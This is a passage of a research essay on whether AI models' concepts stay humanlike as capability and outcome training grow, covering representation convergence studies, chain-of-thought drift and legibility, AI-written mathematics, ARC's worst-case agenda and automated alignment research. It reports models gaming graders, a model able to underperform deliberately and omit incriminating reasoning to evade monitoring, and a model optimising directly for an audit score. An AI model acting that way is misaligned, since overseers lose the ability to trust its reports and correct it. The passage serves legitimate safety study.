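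The dip has attracted more argument than the final fall, because researchers can observe models on either side of it. Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, doubts that the dip exists for language models in *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, a short post written to start a discussion. He says that tiny image models are hard to interpret, but that language models with a single layer are easier to interpret than large ones. A reader suggested that both views could be right if the vertical axis measured how much capability people can explain, instead of what share of it. People may fully understand a tiny language model, but it may do so little that they have explained very little capability.

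Olah replied that people shouldn't take the graph too seriously. He had drawn it for a talk in about 2017 to show a vague intuition he got from looking at image networks. He found that a network for recognising handwritten digits is easy to understand without a hidden layer but very hard with one. Large convolutional networks are perhaps slightly easier, AlexNet noticeably easier, and InceptionV1 easier still. He called these observations unsystematic and gave several possible explanations besides confused concepts. Small networks may memorise quirks of easy datasets, or they may pack more features into overlapping directions, which makes each neuron look muddled even if every feature is clear. The pattern may also be peculiar to vision. For language models, he suspects that overlapping features matter most.

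If overlap causes the dip, better tools could remove it without any change in the models' concepts, and the rise after it would not mean that the concepts had become more human. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, a paper linked in the discussion, counts against reading the rise from AlexNet to InceptionV1 as a general effect of size. The two networks also differ in design, and comparing only two networks cannot show which difference was responsible.

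### Agreement between models

Interpretability to humans might change with capability, but researchers have also measured whether models agree with each other and whether they agree with people. Any one of these can rise without the others. For example, two chess programs might share a concept that no person has, and a person might understand how a model sorts animals without ever sorting them that way herself. Pierucci and colleagues likewise treat intelligibility to humans as independent of whether models share a representation.

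Most of the recent argument is about agreement between models. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as networks become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if their objectives, data and kinds of input differ.

One test compares a vision model with a language model on photographs and their captions. For each photograph, it finds the ten other photographs with the most similar activations in the vision model. It then finds the ten other captions whose activations in the language model are most similar to those of the photograph's own caption. If three of these captions belong to these photographs, the overlap is 30 percent. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average overlap across all the pairs. A second measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities between all items,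 including dissimilar ones. Both scores rose with the language model's capability.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, repeated the test with 1,024 image–text pairs and 204 combinations of a vision model and a language model. They identified two reasons why larger models score higher even by chance. First, larger models have longer activation vectors. The CKA between two unrelated sets of vectors is roughly proportional to d/n, where d is the length of the vectors and n is the number of items, and d/n ranged from 0.19 to 8 in these comparisons. Neighbour overlap hardly has this problem, because its chance level is 10/1,023, or about 1 percent, however long the vectors are. Second, researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare,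 so the best score is more likely to be high by chance.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that pictures and captions no longer matched, recomputed the best score many times, and took a high quantile τ of the results as the level that chance can explain. The calibrated score is

s_cal = max( (s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0 ).

Suppose a small model scores 0.40 where τ is 0.30, and a large one scores 0.50 where τ is 0.42. The large model's raw score is 25% higher, but both calibrated scores are about 0.14.

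After calibration, the correlation with the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance, another global measure, but stayed near 0.85 for neighbour overlap. The distances between neighbours also did not match across models. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks converge on which items are close to each other but not on the overall geometry. They present this as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis. A correlation of 0.45 is weak evidence of global convergence, but it is not evidence against it.

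Two later papers dispute where to draw the line between what converges and what doesn't. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the contrast between local and global measures is confounded with whether they use distances, since neighbour overlap ignores distances and CKA depends on them. The researchers used the minimum spanning tree, the shortest network of links that connects all the items, as a global measure that ignores distances. Overlap between the trees also rose with capability after calibration. When the researchers required the lengths of the shared links to match as well, the trend flattened, and it flattened more as the requirement became stricter.

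In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found that the global measure mostly repeats the local one. Every minimum spanning tree links each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88 percent of those the trees shared. Shi and colleagues also question the calibration, because the chance level of a best match over layers depends on how many dimensions a model effectively uses. In the LLaMA-1 family, calibration changed the trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85, a drop they could predict from the features of single models. When they compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best match, the trend kept its sign, so they consider global convergence an open question.

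Agreement also depends on how fine a distinction the test requires. Shi and colleagues discuss a study by Koepke and colleagues in which neighbour overlap collapsed on larger sets of items. In a larger set of photographs, the ten nearest to a picture of a lighthouse resemble it much more closely, so two models are less likely to choose the same ten. Shi and colleagues found that the overlap stays nearly stable if the number of neighbours grows with the set. On either account, models agree more about broad kinds than about fine distinctions.

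This is some support for the natural abstraction hypothesis, since a network trained on pixels and one trained on words are unlikely to match unless something outside them causes it. But the cause may include human choices as well as nature, because people selected the photographs, as in the DINO experiment, and here also wrote the captions. A stronger test would use data that nobody selected for human interest, such as raw instrument readings.

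Shared neighbours also do not provide the translation that elicitation requires. Two models can represent the same plans as most similar to each other and still differ in which plans they classify as safe.

### Agreement with people

*Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) compared 77 language models with people, using 128 concrete objects such as a lion, a banjo and a car. On each trial, a model read the name of one object and said which of two others was more similar to it. After 35,000 trials per model, an algorithm placed the objects in a 30-dimensional space, so that objects the model judged similar lay close together. The researchers rotated and scaled each model's space to fit one derived from 4.7 million choices by 12,340 people, then measured how much of the variation in the human space it explained.

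Likeness to people correlated with the number of parameters (r = 0.45), the number of layers (0.41) and the amount of training text (0.33). But larger models also tend to differ in other ways, and when the researchers put all the factors into one statistical model, neither parameter count nor the amount of text explained anything further. The strongest predictor was instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. The width of some network components and the length of text a model can handle also helped. Models that had also trained on images were slightly less like people once the other factors were taken into account.

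Studdiford and colleagues cite a study of more than 75 vision models, in which Muttenthaler and colleagues found that training data and objectives strongly predicted how closely a model resembled people, while scale had little effect. Studdiford and colleagues also cite work showing that higher accuracy alone does not make models fail in the ways people do. Neither result suggests that a model's concepts become human simply because the model gets better.

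More capable language models tended to have more humanlike concepts. Similarity to humans had a correlation of 0.74 with scores on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult and varied tasks, and 0.71 with scores on a broad test of knowledge, but only 0.36 with scores on a test of multistep reasoning. The link with knowledge is what one would expect if the models learned their concepts from human writing.

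The method measures answers rather than activations, which is a weakness here. Studdiford and colleagues had good reasons for this choice, including that people and models could take nearly the same test. But the AI that thinks in quantum fields would get a perfect score by predicting what a person would say. Instruction tuning may also help partly because an untuned model is worse at answering in the required form, which adds noise to its judgments. The study used concepts such as lions and banjos, on which even the reply attributed to Yudkowsky expects some agreement. It did not test whether models group cases of consent, deception or loss of control as people do.

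In a smaller comparison, the researchers examined versions of four open models saved at successive stages of training. Likeness generally rose when developers trained a model on example answers and on preferences between answers. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a form of outcome training, had a weaker effect. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, but the result is consistent with the idea that human examples move a model's concepts toward ours and checkable rewards do not.

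### Extrapolating beyond the human range

Suppose that likeness to people does rise steadily with capability. Let c be capability, with c = 1 at human level, and let the likeness score up to that point be

L(c) = 1 − (1 − c)².

The score is 0.75 at c = 0.5 and 1 at c = 1. If the formula still holds above c = 1, the score falls to 0.75 at c = 1.5 and to 0 at c = 2. If models instead keep the human concepts they have acquired, it stays at 1. Measurements below c = 1 cannot distinguish these two outcomes, however precise they are. The formula is invented, but the same problem arises with Wentworth's hypothesis, Shah's forecast and Olah's curve, because all three allow likeness to rise as models approach human level. A rise is mainly evidence against the claim that present models are already utterly alien. For models trained on human text, it is only modest evidence even about other models below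 human level.

Knowing why models' concepts become more like human ones would support extrapolation better than the trend alone. If likeness grows because models that predict better learn structure that exists in the world, it might persist for concepts such as temperature and trees. If it grows because models imitate people more accurately, it should last only while training rewards imitation. The finding that instruction tuning matters more than size fits the second explanation better, at least for the judgments that Studdiford and colleagues measured.

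The models behind these trends are also well below the human level that Olah had in mind. The largest model in the study of similarity judgments had 42 billion parameters. Gröger and colleagues used language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families, which later systems have far surpassed.

No system passes the human level in every skill at once, though. The critic who replied to Shah imagined a system with a third of its concepts below human level, a third at it and a third above. An overall score would average the third above human level, which matters most here, with the rest. Researchers could instead plot similarity to human concepts separately for each skill and look at the skills where models have already passed people. Chess is one, and AlphaZero's declining match with Stockfish's "threats" is the kind of result to look for.

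## How training on outcomes could take language models beyond human concepts

Developers now add outcome training, the method that made AlphaZero strong, to language models that learned most of their concepts from human text. The reward does not require a model to keep those concepts.

### What the reward leaves out

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an unusually pure example of training on outcomes. The company took a pretrained model and trained it on problems in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a program could check. The model wrote out its working, called a chain of thought, before each answer. It earned reward only for a correct answer and for putting the working between the right tags. The researchers skipped the usual stage of training on worked examples because they thought human patterns of reasoning might stop the model from finding better ones. During training,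 the model, named DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6 to 77.9 percent on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition.

For each question, the model made 16 attempts. An attempt with reward rᵢ received the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r),

and training made attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose 4 of the 16 are correct and score 1, while the rest score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. A correct attempt that reads like a textbook gets the same +1.73 as one written in a private shorthand.

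Training on worked examples works differently, because it penalises a model for giving a low probability to the words in the example. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, turn this contrast into theorems. They measure a model π's drift from human language by

LD(π) = E[ KL( P_human(· | x) ‖ π(· | x) ) ],

averaged over prompts x. The KL divergence is large when the model gives a tiny probability to something people would write. They prove that outcome training permits unlimited drift, while training on a fixed distribution of examples keeps drift below some finite bound. The result about outcome training says only that the reward doesn't prevent drift. It doesn't say that drift will happen.

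Their third theorem sounds more alarming. It states that any limit on drift also limits the reward a model can earn, which they take to mean that readable reasoning may cost performance. But the theorem would hold even if the reasoning stayed in perfect English. Suppose people answer a question with "4" nine times in ten and "5" once in ten, and 4 is correct. A model that says "5" with probability ε has a drift, from its answers alone, of

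0.9 ln(0.9 / (1 − ε)) + 0.1 ln(0.1 / ε).

This is 0.37 when ε is one in a thousand and 1.06 when ε is one in a million, and it grows without limit as ε approaches zero, even though the model has only stopped making a human mistake.

Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift can come entirely from the answers, and that they haven't established how much drift a practical level of performance requires. They add that on a problem most people get wrong, typical human reasoning followed by a correct answer would no longer have its ordinary meaning. That is true, but a correct argument in plain English would also differ from what most people write about such a problem, and people could still read it.

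Their experiments bear more directly on concepts. They report that drift appears when a task is new to the model, meaning that training can't simply draw the required behaviour out of the pretrained version. New concepts would also be most useful on these tasks. Separate training runs from the same model and data developed different usages, so at least some of the strange language is an accident of the run and isn't needed for the task.

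### What keeps a model near its starting point

Outcome training can reinforce only what appears in a model's attempts. A pretrained model's attempts resemble human reasoning, so an unfamiliar concept has to turn up in one of them, or build up gradually over many, before training can reinforce it. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) shows how strongly pretraining can influence what models do during outcome training. As outcome training progressed, models' reasoning reverted to the language that dominated their pretraining, even though this badly damaged performance in languages with little training text.

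DeepSeek's training also explicitly penalized the model for departing from a reference model, but this constrained it only loosely. The penalty's weight was 0.001, and the researchers replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps. Over 10,400 steps, the penalty therefore kept the model close to recent versions of itself and much less close to human text.

The need to write out long reasoning is another constraint. A network has a fixed number of layers, so when a chain of steps is too long for one pass through them, the model has to continue it using words it has already written. Those words come from a human vocabulary, and the model learned how to use them from human text.

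More outcome training would weaken all of these constraints, since it gives the model more chances to find and reinforce something unusual. Synthetic data, meaning text that models produce for training other models, could pass the results on. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), the examples that DeepSeek used to start training R1-Zero's successor, DeepSeek-R1, included R1-Zero's own reasoning, which human annotators had filtered and corrected. How much strangeness builds up then depends on the filter. As a toy model, let each generation add an amount d of drift and let filtering remove a fraction f of the total. The drift settles at

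d(1 − f) / f,

which equals d if the filter removes half and 9d if it removes a tenth. With no filter, it grows without limit. A human editor can remove garbled sentences easily enough, but may leave in an ordinary word that has acquired a new meaning.

A model that reasoned in its activations would not have to put its reasoning into words. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had used a method called recurrent depth in part of GPT-6 Astra. In this method, the network feeds the output of a block of layers back into the same block several times before it writes the next word. For example, if a network had 60 layers and ran a block of 20 of them eight times, a calculation could pass through 200 layers between one word and the next, instead of 60.

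OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company had limited its use of the method to keep the model's reasoning legible. He expects monitoring to get harder for other reasons. Several of the experts Kahn interviewed worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the method and taking it further. A looped model that has learned from text still starts with human concepts, and looping doesn't itself create new ones. But the model no longer has to put each intermediate step into words, so a useful distinction that has no word becomes easier for it to use.

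### Strange words and strange concepts

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To correct this in DeepSeek-R1, the researchers added a reward equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that belonged to the target language. In a test on a smaller model with 7 billion parameters, the reward left performance in mathematics about the same and made coding slightly worse. However, the reward can detect only foreign words, not unfamiliar concepts. Mixed language is also weak evidence of such concepts, since bilingual people mix languages too.

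Training on outcomes can sometimes change how a model uses a familiar word. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) examines part of the outcome training of o3, an earlier reasoning model. During this training, o3 increasingly used "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" to refer to whatever might be monitoring or grading it. A reward for using English words would have fully rewarded "watchers" despite its new meaning. The researchers needed extensive manual review to spot these terms.

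Once they had found the terms, though, they could explain what the terms meant. People have long had the concept of somebody checking their work. Sullivan and Koller give an even plainer example from Anthropic's Claude models, in which "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" means that only owners can merge. Strange words often stand for familiar concepts, as office abbreviations do, and a model could equally use a common word for an unfamiliar concept.

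Paraphrasing can help to separate the two. Researchers delete the strange passages from a model's reasoning, let it answer, and record its accuracy. They then put plain-language versions of the passages in their place and see how much accuracy returns:

recovery = (paraphrased − deleted) / (original − deleted).

Suppose a model scores 80 percent with its original reasoning and 50 percent with the strange passages deleted. If replacing those passages with paraphrases raises the score to 77 percent, the paraphrases recover 90 percent of the loss, and ordinary words can convey nearly everything useful in the passages. If the score rises only to 53 percent, they recover 10 percent. The passages might then express a concept that people lack, but the paraphrases might also be poor, or the exact tokens might trigger a useful computation without describing it.

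The researchers should therefore paraphrase some ordinary passages too, to measure how much damage rewording does by itself. They also have to stop the paraphraser from solving the problem and adding the answer to the paraphrase. People should check the paraphrases for machine-only synonyms, such as Gemma's "lack".

The test cannot measure anything if deleting the passages has no effect, which may be common. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes a study in which models did almost as well after researchers removed half of their reasoning steps. The network must have done much of the computation outside those steps, or the steps must have been repetitive.

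Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, reported that removing illegible passages harmed performance, which suggested that models were using text people couldn't read. Part of that evidence has since failed to replicate. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist repeated the test of DeepSeek-R1 with the same 100 science questions and the same automated grader, but ran the model on a different company's servers. The average illegibility score fell from 4.30 to 2.28. About 20 percent of the original responses had scored 7 or more, and none of the new ones did. The model also answered 40.5 percent of the questions correctly, up from 36.6 percent. On the questions where the original text had been least legible, its error rate fell from 78 to 48 percent.

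Much of R1's gibberish therefore came from a faulty installation. Jose accepted this but still thinks other results in the paper show that models make some use of illegible text. He also pointed out that a passage can help a model even if a more readable one would have helped it more.

### Measuring how readable the reasoning is

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, score a chain of thought by how well weaker models can use it to solve the problem, rather than by a grader's opinion. They collected 84,396 chains of thought from 12 open models and gave weaker models progressively longer opening portions of the ones that led to correct answers. The score is averaged over all these portions.

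More accurate models tended to score slightly worse, with a correlation of −0.39. The paper's rankings are more mixed than the claim in its abstract that the highest-performing models rank lowest. GPT-OSS-120B ranked first in accuracy and eleventh in usefulness to weaker models, but Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third in accuracy and first in usefulness. Across the 12 models' overall ranks, the correlation works out at only about −0.17. A low score can also mean that a model's reasoning was terse because it skipped easy steps, not that the reasoning was alien.

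OpenAI's monitorability tests instead measure how far a chain of thought contains incriminating information when a model misbehaves, according to a passage from the company's system card quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. OpenAI reports in *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* that Astra is less monitorable by this measure than its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes and is less likely to include incriminating details. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected. OpenAI saw no evidence of hidden messages inside ordinary-looking text.

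An overseer could understand every word of such a chain of thought and still miss the plan, because the model left it out. This omission matters a great deal for safety, but the model is failing to report familiar concepts, so we learn little from it about whether the model has unfamiliar ones.

### Proofs that people can check but may not follow

Mathematics currently comes closest to a test, because a result can go beyond what anyone knows and still be judged definitively right or wrong. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. The claimed results include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question about which problems are hard to solve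 even approximately.

Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. About 42 percent of the main results had such a proof by late November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Lean confirms that a conclusion follows from its definitions and assumptions. People still have to judge whether the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim and whether the result matters.

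The rest depend on human readers. On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. It also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that its own audit found the problems, but Infobae credits outside experts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

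Independent checking has barely begun. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one of those had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). He said mathematicians would take time to accept the work.

Opinions differ on whether people can follow the proofs. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the papers he looked at cited other mathematicians better. Melissa Lee of Monash University writes in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a senior colleague found the solution to one of his favourite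 problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it "straight into the bin".

An unfamiliar concept could explain these complaints, but bad writing could explain them just as well. OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data and says that future releases should explain the proofs better. By contrast, Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes the company as saying that people worked with the model to prepare the manuscripts for an earlier set of ten results, in August. If experts can rewrite the October proofs clearly, the problem was the writing.

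New definitions would be better evidence, because new concepts normally enter mathematics through definitions. The mathematicians quoted in these accounts talk about errors, citations, writing and volume, but none says whether the proofs introduce new definitions. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) describes AI systems as starting to find connections that lead researchers in unexpected directions, which sounds more like AlphaZero's new combinations of old ideas than new concepts. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points in May, and that the disproof has already inspired further work. If so, people understood enough of the disproof to build on it.

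Even a complete list of definitions could miss the concept that mattered. Lean requires every new definition to rest on earlier ones, so a checked proof can't depend on a notion that nobody has spelled out. But the model may have used such a notion to find the proof. Take the identity

x⁴ + 4 = (x² + 2x + 2)(x² − 2x + 2).

The identity x⁴ + 4 = (x² + 2x + 2)(x² − 2x + 2) shows that x⁴ + 4 is never prime for whole numbers x above 1. Anyone who can multiply brackets can confirm it, but the multiplication doesn't explain how somebody thought of those two factors. A long machine proof may contain hundreds of correct but unexplained choices like this, and the idea that guided them may exist only in the network's activations.

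If the model posed some of the questions itself, they might also reveal which distinctions it treats as important, even where its proofs don't. Several mathematicians suggested that it did, according to Infobae. They doubt that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the questions, which were very specific or ran against what experts believed. OpenAI didn't respond when a journalist asked.

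### Whether present models still cannot show the failure

The claim that present AI models cannot test these assumptions is too strong once developers add a lot of outcome training. The training argument concerned models that learn by predicting human writing. In mathematics and coding, developers now also reward models for results that people have not reached, so an unfamiliar concept could be useful enough for a model to learn. A researcher who put the chance that text-trained models contain no troublesome concepts at 14 in 15 should probably put it lower for these models, at least in those subjects.

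But nobody has yet demonstrated the failure. When researchers have explained an odd piece of reasoning, the cause has been a familiar concept under another name or a badly configured server. Some odd passages remain unexplained, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed enough about the model behind the 722 manuscripts for anyone to tell how much of its ability comes from outcome training. The evidence fits a model that has moved some way from human language but hardly at all from human concepts, and it also fits a model with new concepts that never appear in what it writes.

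The scoring argument has weakened less. Lean can check a proof, but it can't score a person's explanation of the idea behind it. To test the explanation, researchers would have to teach the idea to mathematicians and see whether it helped them prove something new, much as Schut and colleagues did with chess puzzles.

The elicitation assumption is easier to test here. Researchers could ask the model which of its unchecked proofs are sound, record the answers, and then try to formalise the proofs. A human simulator would call a false proof sound if it convinces referees, while a direct translator would report the flaw. Checking the proofs in Lean could eventually distinguish the two without anyone having to write an answer key. A failed attempt at formalisation wouldn't prove an argument wrong, so researchers would need a checked counterexample or a specific invalid step. A model that passed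 would have given true answers about work beyond its overseers' ability. But unlike consent, "sound proof" is a concept that people have already defined exactly and that outcome training in mathematics rewards a model for tracking.

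## What developers can do while the assumptions remain untested

Developers will keep building more capable systems before anyone knows whether either assumption holds for those systems. They can do any or all of four things: look for safety methods that would work even in the worst case, keep testing the systems they have, hand the research to AI agents, or claim less about what their tests show. These approaches differ most in whether anyone would notice if an assumption failed.

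### Designing for the worst case

Christiano and colleagues worked through their proposals for the SmartVault as a game between a builder, who proposes a training method, and a breaker, who describes how it might fail. A round has five steps:

1. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter.
2. The breaker describes a test case, including how the predictor and the humans each reason.
3. The builder says which reporter training should produce in that case.
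4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training might produce instead.
5. The builder can argue that the case is implausible, or that training would find the good reporter after all.

If the builder wins the argument, the breaker looks for another case. If the breaker wins, the builder needs another method.

In an invented example, the builder mounts a second camera behind the pedestal and uses its footage to label the training clips. The breaker describes a reporter that predicts the footage from both cameras and reports what a person who watched both would conclude. It answers every training question correctly but fails when a thief fools both cameras. The method has to work in every case that is consistent and physically possible, so the builder can't dismiss this failure by replying that such a thief is very unlikely.

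Developers can play this game without a superhuman model, because the breaker only has to describe one. The breaker doesn't even need to understand the model's concepts, as the Bayes net with no variable for "diamond" showed. To win, though, the breaker must show that the model understands the question, gives an unambiguously wrong answer and knows that the answer is wrong.

Christiano and colleagues chose the worst case because they fear a method that works on human-level systems could fail soon afterwards, with little warning and too little time to replace it. They also think simple cases on paper may allow faster progress than experiments on messy networks. At best, the game produces a method that survives every attack and is ready for practical tests, though there could still be a counterexample that no breaker thought of.

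The Alignment Research Center has since turned to explanations meant for an algorithm to use, which people would not need to understand. The center's *Competing with sampling* describes explanations written in a formal language. These could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, so the plan would not need the interpretability assumption. The center aims to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic, even if that is far too rare to turn up in tests.

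Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the explanation shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is (10⁻⁶)³ = 10⁻¹⁸. Researchers would need about 10¹⁸ runs on random inputs to estimate this directly, but they could estimate the probabilities of the three conditions separately with about 3 million runs in total.

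The center conjectures that an algorithm with a good enough explanation can always do at least as well as random sampling. Let M be the network's output and G the algorithm's estimate of its average. In the time it takes to run the network 1/ε² times, G should satisfy

(G − E[M])² ≤ ε² · Var(M),

on average over many questions about the network. The right-hand side is the expected squared error of sampling with the same number of runs.

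So far, the center has achieved this for wide networks with random weights. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports results for simple networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each. The best algorithms beat sampling across seven orders of magnitude of computation, and sometimes matched its accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. They often took longer to run than sampling, because nobody had optimised the code for the hardware.

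A random network has learned nothing, so these results don't yet apply to any learned concept. The algorithms assume that activations are nearly Gaussian and track small departures from a Gaussian distribution, but more complicated departures can matter much more in a trained network. The center compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction and expects extending it to trained networks to be much harder.

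*Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, by a researcher who worked at the center until January 2025, gives reasons to doubt that this step is possible. An explanation has to accept some facts as given, such as that "Obama" usually follows "Barack". But if it also accepts "the model behaves well when asked" as given, it could fail to reveal that the model behaves well only to avoid detection. A model may also contain the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without connecting them, and the search could waste all its effort deriving Newton's theory of gravity to connect them.

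A 2026 reply, apparently by Christiano, says the center now has clearer answers. The center would prefer whichever facts about the data are simplest and still imply the model's behaviour. "Obama follows Barack" is a simple fact, while "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself. But according to the reply, separating facts about the data from the model's computation still takes real work.

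In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano estimates about a 10 percent chance of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI arrives, and a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing alignment and control methods break down before then. In a comment under the post, he defines "break down" as being unable to get competitive work out of an AI system without it taking over. He thinks it fairly likely that existing methods could work in principle but developers will apply them too poorly. He calls this one of the main arguments against a project like his, since the effort might do more good elsewhere.

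Even if the plan succeeds, a detector has to decide which outputs count as catastrophic. *Competing with sampling* suggests using a group of language models to investigate each output carefully, though it acknowledges that a smarter model might fool them. The center thinks its research can address this too, but the problem resembles the original one, because the detector has to apply a human concept to a system that may know more than the detector does.

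### Repeating tests on the closest available systems

The available systems closest to a future superhuman system are those that get their concepts in the most similar way, not necessarily the largest. If the future system is trained heavily on outcomes, they include language models with a lot of outcome training in mathematics and code. The most informative test would compare versions of one model saved at successive stages of outcome training with a control that received the same amount of extra training on human text. If a measurement changes across the saved versions but not in the control, outcome training is the likely cause.

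One thing to measure is how much of a model's ability its labelled features leave unexplained. Researchers could measure the share of activation variance, but the experiments with the Jacobian lens showed that a small share of the variance can carry most of what matters. A better measure would use performance. Let p be the model's score on a set of tasks, q its score when researchers keep only the part of the activations that well-tested labels cover, and r its score when they replace all of it with an average. The unexplained share is

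u = (p − q) / (p − r).

Suppose an early version scores 80, 74 and 20, which gives u = 6/60, or 10 percent. If a later version scores 85, 59 and 20, u rises to 26/65, or 40 percent, so people can account for less of what the model does even though it has improved.

Disagreement between labellers is another possible sign. Two labellers independently describe a feature, and each then uses their description to predict when the feature fires on new inputs. If the predictions differ, at least one description is wrong. It would be more worrying if the labellers agreed but were both wrong. Two language models could easily make the same mistake about an unfamiliar concept, so at least one labeller should be a human specialist.

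| Warning sign | What would cause concern | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Share of performance that labelled features leave unexplained | It rises with outcome training but not in the control | Proposal. Gurnee and colleagues published a related figure for variance: the J-space never exceeds 10 percent |
| Labellers who agree but predict wrongly | Later versions have more features of this kind | Proposal |
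| Accuracy recovered when plain language replaces strange passages of reasoning | It falls as outcome training continues | Proposal |
| Answers that repeat human experts' mistakes | They become more common on questions that a proof checker or experiment later settles | Proposal |
| How much incriminating information a model's reasoning contains when it misbehaves | It falls from one model to the next | OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol |

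Developers should avoid training on any of these signs, because rewarding readable reasoning, for example, might improve only the wording. Elicitation tests should include harder datasets like those of Canavan and colleagues, which exposed failures that could otherwise go unnoticed.

If this works well, developers will see a problem emerge while the systems are still weak enough to study. They should decide in advance what result would make them stop, because they could explain away almost any single increase as a flaw in the instrument.

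Christiano doubts that such warnings would be enough. Developers who detect misalignment may have no good way to fix it, and he wouldn't bet that watching a method fail would suggest a better one. Also, if a model's unfamiliar concept matches a human one on every test input, none of these signs will change, and the difference may appear only after deployment.

### Handing the problem to AI researchers

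*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes AI agents that tried to train bad behaviour out of other models. For each of ten kinds of failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method, trained a small open model for about half an hour and received a score. The agents could see each other's results and build on them.

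The score measures how much of the gap to perfect performance a method closes. For each benchmark it is

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline),

and the agents maximised the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks. If a method closes 80, 80 and 10 percent of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 57 percent, but the geometric mean is only 40 percent. A method therefore can't do well by ignoring one benchmark. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

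For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The researchers also tested selected methods with Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour in a model. The methods reduced the failures in almost every comparison, and the gains on the hidden benchmarks also appeared in models up to 4.7 times larger.

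Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers to propose methods, giving each up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven failures the researchers worked on, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that, for deception, the agents closed 82 percent of the gap in one run, while six researchers averaged 20 percent. This comparison favours the agents because they made more than 150 attempts, while the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score.

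In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65 percent on Petri's alignment audit, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 was optimising directly for the Petri score, so the 65 percent is weaker evidence of general improvement than the earlier Petri results.

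People had specified all ten target failures in human terms:

- sycophancy
- jailbreaks
- prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in the data a model reads)
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination
- social bias
- privacy violation
- reward hacking
- concealing uncertainty

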